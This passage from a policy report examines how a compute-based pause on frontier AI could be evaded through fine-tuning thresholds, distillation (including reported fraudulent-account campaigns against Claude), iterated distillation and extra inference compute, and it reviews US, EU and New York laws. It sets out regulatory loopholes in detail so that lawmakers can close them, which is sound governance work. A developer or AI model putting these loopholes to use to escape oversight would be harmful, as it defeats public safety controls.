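The calculation may set the line too low for further pre-training, and it sets it much too high for reasoning training. It applies the exponent to the whole error, although some error remains however much compute a developer uses. If half the error is of that kind, a 2% fall in the total means a 4% fall in the removable part, which takes 0.96^(−1/0.15), or about 1.31 times the compute (31% more). The scaling law also describes pre-training, not reasoning training. The training that produced o1 probably used less than 10% of the original compute, so the rule would not have covered it.

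A developer could exploit the rule's cutoff for counting further training. If a base model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning adds 14% (1.26 × 10^24), the total is 1.026 × 10^25. That is above Model X, but the fine-tuning does not count, so the model is legal. If a smaller base model used 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning adds 15.5%, the total is about 1.005 × 10^25. Here the fine-tuning does count, so the model is illegal even though it used less compute than the first.

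Pistillo and Villalobos also state that, under the 15% rule, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be subject to the American threshold, then 10^26. This does not follow, because adding 15% to such a model brings it to only 1.7 × 10^25. It would need fine-tuning worth 567% of its original compute to reach 10^26. The smallest base that a 15% addition could bring to the threshold is about 8.7 × 10^25, though a much smaller base can cross it with enough further training, as Composer 2.5's proportions suggest. Pistillo and Villalobos may have confused the base with the fine-tuning, since 1.5 × 10^25 is 15% of 10^26. The error matters because they use the figure to argue that regulators would have fewer than ten developers to monitor.

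### How laws count further training

The laws that deal with further training use thresholds to impose duties such as testing and reporting. None bans a model for crossing a threshold, but they are the best available drafts of a rule for counting further training.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces the final version of California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The bill treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A more lightly modified copy counted as a derivative of the original. Both provisions applied only if the original was already a covered model, trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A developer could have started from a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trained it further, in the proportions of Composer 2.5, to reach 6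 × 10^26. On Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, the bill would not have counted the additional training, though a court might have disagreed and held that it was part of the model's training.

California's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law in September 2025 and closed this gap. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but counts the operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as those used in the original training run.

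The AI Act also uses a running total. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as Model X's. Recital 111, a passage that explains the law's purpose, includes all computation "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and names fine-tuning as an example. The European Commission counts any compute that directly updates a model's parameters and tells developers to keep monitoring the total after release. Reasoning training therefore fits easily under the word "cumulative", although Caputo worried that covering reasoning models would require quite a broad reading of it. When a developer expands a model by copying in parameters, the Commission also counts the compute used to train those parameters. It does not count compute used to train reward models, which Epoch AI regards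 as one of the main omissions.

Developers' estimates need only be accurate to within 30%. A developer whose true total was 1.026 × 10^25 could honestly report 9.9 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold. That tolerance is sensible for a reporting duty, but in a pause it would exceed many of the differences in dispute.

A separate test applies when another company does the training: it normally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a proportion because processing the same amount of new data takes twice as much compute on a model twice the size, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for larger models. In 2025 it thought few modifications would meet the test, but Composer 2.5 exceeds the threshold by a factor of about 17.

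The table applies each rule to the earlier example, a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then given 14% more training. It divides the Californian thresholds by ten so that all of them match Model X.

| Rule | What it does with further training | Result for a total of 1.026 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal | Counts it above 15% of the original | Below the limit |
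| SB 1047, final version | Counts it only if the base was already covered | Below the limit, unless a court read "trained" broadly |
| SB 53 | Adds it to the original run | Above the limit |
| AI Act, same developer | Adds it to the running total | Above the limit, but within the margin of error |
| AI Act, another company | New duties above one third of the original | No new duties |

A pause should follow SB 53 and count all training compute, including what is used to train an existing model further. That still would not catch the rival with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, because a compute total does not measure how much each operation achieves. Epoch AI considered whether better accounting could solve this and concluded that nobody yet understands well enough how different uses of compute interact and contribute to capability. A separate cap on post-training, as in the Machine Intelligence Research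 Institute's draft agreement, is one way around the problem.

### Small updates and harmless projects

Some developers no longer release models in distinct versions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' reactions to its coding model, trains the model on them and ships an improved version as often as every five hours. At that pace, one product would go through about 1,750 versions a year. The reported gains are small. In one comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

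If a rule compares each version only with the one before, a developer can get around it through a series of small additions. Adding 14% to the latest version's compute six times, with the count restarting each time, more than doubles the total. To prevent this, Pistillo and Villalobos count fine-tuning in the aggregate. The Commission's running total does the same for a model's own developer, but its one-third test could miss additions made by a chain of companies. If one company adds 30% to a base of 9 × 10^24 and the next adds 30% to the result, the model reaches 1.5 × 10^25 without either company passing the test. The Commission says it will also judge cases individually.

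A named reference model is useful here because a regulator can compare every version with the same model, however small the latest update was. Frequent testing can also be practical. Cursor already benchmarks each new version before release to make sure it has not become worse, and a regulator could require a similar check that it has not become too capable. This check would cover only skills that are quick to test.

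Counting all further training toward the limit could block even small changes to existing models. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. If Model X were free to download and the limit were exactly its own 10^25 FLOP, a student who fine-tuned it to write recipes would go over the limit with the first operation. The European Commission set its one-third test high for this reason, and its *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will not meet it. A company whose fine-tuning does meet the test mostly has to document its own changes, whereas under a pause it would have to stop training.

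Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their 15% threshold would exempt small projects because reaching it would cost them too much. Training at 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million, so only a large organization could spend 15% of that on fine-tuning. At Model X's scale and the same price per operation, 15% costs about $1.5 million, which many start-ups could afford.

A lower exemption would serve a pause better. The law could exempt further training that totals no more than 1% of Model X's compute, or 10^23 FLOP, counted from the original base model. This would exempt nearly all ordinary fine-tuning and keep an exempt model's total compute to at most 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. Reasoning training on the scale of o1's would probably exceed the limit. A method as efficient as UL2R could still stay under it, so regulators would need the power to test an exempt model whose abilities improved unexpectedly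 sharply.

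## Distillation and training on a model's own output

A developer can also train a model by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model and picks up some of its abilities without repeating its training. The method is mostly harmless. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation complicates a pause because a student's abilities depend partly on compute that somebody else used, perhaps years earlier.

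### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer with access to Model X could distill it in four steps:

1. Write a large set of prompts that cover the skills the student should learn.
2. Have Model X answer them, preferably with its reasoning written out.
3. Throw away the bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the arithmetic.
4. Train the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time, as in pre-training.

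A developer that owns the teacher can use more than its text. Before choosing each token, the teacher computes a probability for every possible one, and the student can learn to match all of these probabilities. The student's error on each token is then:

error = −Σ p(w) · log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the teacher is predicting the next word after "The patient went to see a" and gives "doctor" 70%, "specialist" 25% and "nurse" 5%. A student trained on these probabilities learns more from each example than one trained on the text alone, because it sees which other words would have been reasonable as well as the one in the text.

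Outsiders usually see only a model's text, but they can ask for text that is especially useful for training. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning step by step. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which gave DeepSeek a reward model for reinforcement learning.

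A student model trained only to imitate its teacher usually ends up somewhat weaker than the teacher. It can overtake the teacher if it is also trained directly on the task, as in kickstarting, a related method that Pistillo and Villalobos describe.

### When distillation evades a pause

Suppose a start-up distills Model X into a student that scores nearly as well. A capability-relative pause allows this by design, because the student is no more powerful than X. But more people now have most of X's abilities, possibly without its safeguards. Anthropic considers it unlikely that illicitly distilled models keep the original models' protections against misuse. A government worried about the spread of existing abilities would need a separate rule.

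Now suppose the student fully matches X after only 10^24 FLOP of training. It is still legal under the capability-relative pause, because it is no more powerful than X. But if the government had instead capped training at 5 × 10^24 FLOP because it considered models like X too dangerous to build, the student would evade the purpose of the cap. It would have the abilities the cap was meant to prevent, after using only a fifth of the permitted compute. The same distillation is therefore lawful under the pause but exploits a loophole in the compute limit.

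A developer could also train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it secret and sell only a student distilled from it. Pistillo and Villalobos call this teacher an "incognito" model. If the student is more powerful than X, testers can detect that. If it only matches X, selling it is legal under a capability-relative pause. But the developer already broke the pause by training a teacher more powerful than X, which is still running inside the company, and testing the student might not reveal this. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the success of this strategy depends on how thoroughly the authorities verify reported compute and whether they look for unreleased models.

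### How much compute distillation saves

Most published measurements are from before 2025. MiniLLM, a 2023 experiment, found that the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 2.5 times less compute. In 2018, researchers found that a kickstarted game-playing agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer training steps, and that its final performance was 42% higher. A 2022 study of reusing trained agents found savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

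Pistillo and Villalobos use results like these to suggest that the law allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold. That is a reasonable upper guess, but the evidence for language models is weak. Several of their examples show only that a student was smaller than its teacher. TinyBERT, for instance, was 7.5 times smaller than BERT, an early language model from Google. A smaller model takes less compute to train, but its size doesn't show whether it is as good as its teacher. Their most striking figure, a student that took 50 times less compute than its teacher, doesn't show this either.

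When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published a more useful comparison. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model in two ways. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on a 2024 mathematics competition. After training instead on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, it scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. DeepSeek did not calculate a compute saving from these scores, and the base model already had knowledge from its own pre-training. Still, the result suggests that a smaller model can acquire reasoning ability more easily by training on a stronger model's output than through reinforcement learning alone.

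Distillation can use far less text than pre-training. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges that Anthropic reported. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens (an assumed figure), the answers would total about 13 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base on 14.8 trillion, so training a model of that size on the answers once would add about 0.1% to its compute. Anthropic did not say how much its rivals' models had improved, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. But MiniMax evidently valued the answers, because when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

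### Whether the teacher's compute counts

Under a compute limit, whether a student model exceeds the limit depends heavily on whether the regulator counts the teacher's compute. For example, a student might be trained with 10^24 FLOP on answers from Model X, which took 10^25 FLOP to train. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if X uses 100 billion parameters for each token and wrote 10 billion tokens of answers, writing them took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

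| What the rule counts | Total | Result under a limit of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 10^24 | Below |
| The student's training and the writing of the answers | 1.002 × 10^24 | Below |
| The student's training and the teacher's training | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |
| The student's training, with the limit lowered tenfold for distilled models, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest | 10^24 | Exactly at the lowered limit |

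The EU's AI Act partly addresses the reuse of models, although Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that it does not. Recital 111 lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count toward a model's training compute. This would probably cover generating X's answers, but that adds only 0.2% to the student's total. The Act does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count a teacher's training if it was part of the same developer's project, but exempt models that others have released openly. They would accept estimates for outside models that a developer pays to query. The student in the example would therefore count as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if X's developer made it, but about 10^24 if a rival did.

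Always counting the teacher's compute toward the student would stop harmless work, just as counting all fine-tuning would. Even a tiny recipe-writing model trained on X's answers would be over the limit. Chains of models would also be hard to trace. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2.5, on Claude's answers, a regulator would have to decide whether Claude's compute also counted toward Composer. Anthropic's report does not establish that Moonshot did this.

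A better rule would apply the limit to every training run, including runs for unreleased models, and would ban students of any teacher that exceeded the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly propose that regulatory duties cover a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold. In a pause, such a ban would remove much of the commercial reward for training a teacher in secret. Students of lawful teachers could stay legal unless they outperformed X. A government that wants to keep models well below X would need a stricter rule, and the tenfold adjustment is a rough but usable starting point.

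### Iterated distillation and amplification

The teacher can also be the same model with more time to think. In the first step, called amplification, a developer has a model reason at length or make many attempts at a problem, which produces better answers than the model would give straight away. In the second step, distillation, the developer trains the next version to give those better answers directly. The developer can then repeat both steps with the new version.

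Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this cycle could greatly improve language models without larger pre-training runs. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It started as a network with random parameters that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. In each round, two copies played 25,000 games against each other, running the network thousands of times to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the eventual winners and the moves that the search had favored. The improved network made the search better in the next round.

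Within 72 hours AlphaGo Zero could beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. After 40 days its estimated rating with search was 5,185, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. The cycle had therefore made the network itself highly skilled, although the best play still required search during the game.

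For a language model, Ord suggests starting with a model like GPT-4o, letting it reason at length, and training a successor to produce the final answers without the reasoning. He mentions suggestions that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to train o3, which would be roughly one round of this process. He cautions that the gains might level off quickly, that each new version might need many more parameters, or that the engineering might take years. The method might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. That last concern seems the most serious, because nobody can score a business plan or a legal argument as reliably as a game of Go.

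An invented example shows what a successful cycle would do to a pause. A developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Each round of reasoning and retraining takes another 4 × 10^23 and improves the model as much as 30% more pre-training compute would. After ten rounds the developer has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than Model X took. The model, however, performs like one pre-trained with:

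5 × 10^24 × 1.3^10 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP

A limit of 10^25 FLOP would never apply, even if the regulator counted every operation. A capability-relative pause would stop the developer after the third round, when the model reaches the equivalent of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but only if somebody tests the model after each round. The steady 30% gain is a generous assumption, since AlphaGo Zero's improvement eventually stopped.

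Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for signs that laboratories were already doing this, including changes in model size. The Chinchilla scaling laws give the best balance between parameters and data for a given training budget. Developers have increasingly trained smaller models on more data than these laws recommend, and models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla optimum. Smaller models need less compute to produce training data.

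The cost of running models has also fallen. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running models on a standard set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a median factor of about 73 a year. At that rate, a batch of reasoning that costs $1 million today would cost about $14,000 in a year. The estimate is very uncertain. Averaging the same data differently gives a factor of 32,000 a year, which drops to 27 if one outlying group of models is removed.

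These trends make the cycle more affordable, but they are weak evidence that anyone is running it. Companies with hundreds of millions of users have good reason to make models small and cheap anyway. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, so a 73-fold fall in cost does not mean a 73-fold fall in the number of operations a regulator would count. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the cycle is "not directly observable" in the data. The cycle may also have a natural limit, since one study that Ruiloba Portilla cites found that a model below a certain size cannot learn rare and complex tasks however much data it gets.

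Outsiders may not know that a company is running the cycle. Ord warns that a company could run it internally for a long time, because he reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only once a company deploys a model in the EU. He recommends making companies disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones. New York has since taken a small step in that direction. From January 2027, large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. A capability-relative pause would require testing every round, which is much more than New York requires.

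### Laws on distillation

New York also came close to regulating distillation directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, imposed safety duties on the developers of frontier models. Its original version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million.

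The clause had several gaps. It applied only to students trained directly from a model that met the 10^26 threshold, so a student's student was exempt. It defined distillation as supervised learning, meaning training on examples of correct outputs, so it might not have covered training in which the teacher only graded answers. It also required the student to be smaller than the teacher, which would exclude most rounds of iterated distillation. The duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a newcomer that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model would have had none.

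Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version removed the distillation clause. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, confirms the removal and notes that the new definition follows the one in California's Senate Bill 53 almost word for word. The definition therefore counts the compute used to train an existing model further. But a student model trained from scratch on a teacher's answers is not a modified version of the teacher, so the teacher's compute almost certainly does not count. From January 2027, a developer could distill a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations into one trained with 2 × 10^25, and the law would cover only the teacher.

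The U.S. government has concentrated on foreign companies. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced in April, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve bypassing access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms of service that forbid such training. The government could infer that the purpose was to build or improve another model from the volume and pattern of the queries.

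The bill would order an assessment of which foreign companies are responsible. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, the bill would also create a public list of attackers and authorize sanctions against them. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a page that tracks the bill, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none. But in mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, agrees that existing laws are probably too weak to stop large-scale extraction, but wants the bill narrowed to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

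FDD Action describes the bill as closing a loophole in American controls on chip exports. Those controls limit compute, so distillation evades them. The bill would do little for a capability-relative pause, because it depends on whether the teacher's owner gave permission, not on how powerful either model is. It would treat a foreign company as an attacker for using false accounts to train a student much weaker than Model X. X's own developer could train a far stronger teacher in secret and distill it freely, because the bill exempts any training the model's owner has authorized.

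## Spending more computation when the model runs

A developer or a customer can also get better results from Model X without training anything, by using more inference compute on each task. A ban that applies only to training does not cover this.

A model can use the extra compute to reason for longer in a single run or to attempt a problem several times. Longer reasoning lets it build on earlier steps and correct its mistakes. When it makes repeated attempts, it starts afresh each time, and a person or a program selects one of the answers. Developers often combine the two methods.

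If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem one time in five (p = 0.2) has a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, of getting at least one right answer in ten attempts. For a harder problem with p = 0.001, it needs about 2,200 attempts to reach the same probability. Each large increase in attempts thus brings more hard problems within reach. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often rises steadily with each tenfold increase in attempts, across four orders of magnitude.

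The 89% is the chance that at least one of the ten answers is right. Picking one of them at random still gives only a 20% chance of a right answer. Taking the most common answer works if the wrong answers differ from one another, but fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Generating many answers works best when a right one is easy to recognize, as when a program passes its tests or a stolen password opens an account. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which covers ten leading models, reports a persistent gap between producing a right answer and selecting it.

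### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Ord argued in February 2025 that inference compute could break the whole strategy of regulating AI by training compute. The argument runs as follows:

1. A training threshold is meant to separate the few models that could be dangerous from the many that could not.
2. A model becomes more capable when it gets more inference compute.
3. The improvement can be large enough for a model below the threshold to match one above it.
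4. The threshold does not count compute that people spend running the finished model.
5. The threshold therefore misses some systems as capable as those it was meant to catch.

The third premise carries most of the weight. Ord offers a rule of thumb for it, in orders of magnitude (OOM):

effective OOM = OOM of pre-training + 0.7 × OOM of extra inference

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The rule of thumb gives 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP, which is close. By the same rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 27 times the usual inference compute to match Model X.

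Extra inference compute is a more direct problem for a capability-relative pause, because Model X itself is legal. With 100 times the usual amount, X would perform like a model trained with about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which nobody would be allowed to build.

The total compute needed depends on how often somebody does this. Suppose X uses 100 billion parameters for each token and normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer. An answer then takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Using 10,000 times as much compute raises that to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, still only one five-millionth of X's training compute. A criminal gang with a single valuable target might well pay for that. A company that answered a billion questions a day this way would use as much compute every day as 200 training runs of Model X. So the loophole is most useful for a small number of important tasks, and a pause would still keep the higher level of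 ability out of mass use for a while.

Ord later softened the claim in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), saying that inference compute would "complicate" the use of thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute also improve when they get more inference compute, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. That is a good defense of a law meant to find and supervise the few most capable models, but a weaker defense of a pause, which is supposed to keep every system below a fixed level of ability, even if a larger model could do more.

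### The exchange rate between training and inference

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 how far developers could reduce training compute by using more compute at inference, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates. When a model makes repeated attempts and its answers are hard to check, a developer could save one order of magnitude of training compute by using 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. When the answers are easy to check, the saving could reach three orders of magnitude, but would require six more orders of magnitude of inference compute. Easy checking therefore lets developers save much more training compute, though not at a better rate.

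Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute can generally make up for about two orders of magnitude less training compute, after which performance usually levels off. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute can make up for three to four less in training. These figures do not independently confirm the 2023 estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson, because they draw on those estimates and share an author with them. Reasoning models hardly existed when the 2023 estimates were made.

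Ruiloba Portilla tested this trade-off in August 2026 by grouping public benchmark results by the models' training compute and the number of tokens they wrote, then averaging the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

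The table shows how much extra inference compute a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need to match Model X under each estimate. For simplicity, the calculation uses a constant exchange rate between training and inference compute over each estimate's whole range.

| Estimate | Extra inference, in OOM | Training saved, in OOM | Inference needed to match Model X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, answers expensive to check | 1.45 | 1 | 28 times |
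| Villalobos and Atkinson, answers cheap to check | 6 | 3 | 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 2 to 3 | About 2 | 10 to 32 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 18 to 100 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 1 | 0.7 | 27 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | 1 | 25 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 1.16 | 1 | 14 times |

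The estimates roughly agree that using a few dozen times the usual inference compute can make up for a tenfold gap in training compute. But they are less reliable than they look in a table. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models into bands half an order of magnitude wide, so the real gap between a "10^24" and a "10^25" model could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate, and the models in the two groups were made at different times with different methods.

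Tokens are an imperfect measure of inference compute too, because a small model does less work per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as it should under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 10^24 model needs about a third as many operations per token as a 10^25 model. Evading the pause by generating fourteen times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take only about 4.5 times as many operations.

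### Where the gains stop

Ord's jump from 10^24 to 10^27 depends on the trade lasting for three orders of magnitude of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that performance levels off in models from every release period, and that models with more training compute score higher at any given number of tokens. On this evidence, a small model with unlimited time does not catch up with a much larger one. But the analysis leaves out repeated attempts followed by selection, the technique for which the trade lasted longest in the 2023 estimates. It therefore weakens Ord's argument as it applies to longer reasoning, but provides little evidence about tasks such as hacking, where an attacker can make thousands of attempts and see at once which one worked.

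Longer reasoning can make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes tests of two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 60 competition mathematics problems, with token limits ranging from 500 to 16,000. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell.

Agents that use tools can keep improving for much longer. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems produced better solutions as their token use rose from 100,000 to 100 million, but the gain from each further tenfold increase eventually shrank. The paper compared them with plain repeated sampling, using Elo ratings like those of chess players. Making ten times as many independent attempts raises the rating by 400 points, because the best answer in the larger batch beats the best in the smaller one ten times out of eleven. That calculation again assumes that somebody can tell which answer is best.

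The gain also depends on the task and the size of the model. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On another test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that small models make good use of extra tokens on easier problems but struggle on hard, long ones. If so, evading a pause this way would be hardest on the tasks that matter most for a pause. But each gain was measured by comparing only two reasoning settings, so this is weak evidence.

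The plateaus may move. The number of tokens that models can use before their scores stop rising has generally grown since 2024, according to Ruiloba Portilla. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau. A legislature that relied on today's plateaus would need to recheck them every year.

### What larger test budgets reveal

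The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much a model's score depends on the compute that testers allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a main experiment that tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It also includes results from two cybersecurity tests, which bring the total to 12 models.

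Each model made ten attempts at every task in the five main benchmarks, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When its working memory filled up, the model summarized its earlier work and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, it got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
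| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The averages cover large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software gains are small because the usual budgets for those tests are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the work, reports a rise of about 25% on the two software tests when the budget goes from 1 million tokens to 10 million. HealthBench is a real exception, since every model plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens.

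The cybersecurity results matter most for a pause. About 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimated that a leading model has an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a human roughly 2 hours if it can use 2.5 million tokens, and one that takes 14 hours if it can use 50 million. The larger budget also made progress among models released over the past year look about 60% faster, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

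McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was right, and in the cybersecurity tests the model found out when it had succeeded. This is fair for hacking, because a real attacker can also see whether a break-in worked, but it is too generous for tasks where nobody can check the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it.

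### Measuring Model X at a stated budget

These results mean that "more powerful than Model X" is an incomplete definition unless the law specifies how much inference compute each model gets. Suppose X scores 60 on a test with 1 million tokens and 66 with 10 million, while a newer model, Z, scores 58 with 1 million and 72 with 10 million. Z would be legal if tested at the smaller budget but illegal at the larger one. AISI's results suggest that such cases would be common.

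Testing both models at one modest computation budget would be cheap and repeatable, but it would reward developers for building models that look unremarkable in the test and do much better when a customer pays for more computation. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. A pause could therefore require that Z not beat X at any budget up to a stated maximum.

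That maximum should depend on what a likely attacker could pay. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a similar standard, in which testers ask what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time. The dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, so a budget fixed in tokens would soon be too low. A regulator would have to raise it regularly and test X again each time.

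This would be expensive. Testing one model on a benchmark of 100 tasks, with five attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt, could use 5 billion tokens. AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as the budget grows.

Matched budgets make the comparison between X and Z fair, but they don't limit X itself. In the example, X scores six points more with 10 million tokens than with 1 million, and comparing X with another model will never identify that gain as a violation.

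### When a customer buys the extra computation

Suppose Model X's developer sells it with an ordinary reasoning limit, and a customer pays for 1,000 times as much reasoning. This would not violate a ban on training, because nobody has trained anything. But the 2023 letter referred to "AI systems", and a court might decide that X with a huge inference budget is a different and more powerful system. The court would then have to decide whether the pause was broken by the developer that offered the setting, the cloud company that supplied the chips or the customer who placed the order. Ord describes this difficulty as a move from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses of objects.

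The company that sells a setting is the obvious one to hold responsible for it, because it sets the limit on each request and can test the model at that limit beforehand. Inference compute is already a product in its own right. Ord noted in early 2025 that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

Repeated attempts are much harder to attribute. A customer can send the same question 1,000 times at the ordinary setting and pick out the best answer with a private program. The provider sees 1,000 ordinary requests, or fewer if the customer spreads them over several accounts. Only the customer knows that all this computation went into one answer, so lawmakers would have to put the duty on the customer and ask the provider to watch for suspicious volumes.

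If X is free to download, there may be no provider. Goemans and colleagues cite an openly available Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters that, using a new method for combining many attempts, performed on a par with OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. They worry that this narrows the gap between closed models, whose owners can impose safeguards, and open models, which anyone can run.

### Repairing the rule

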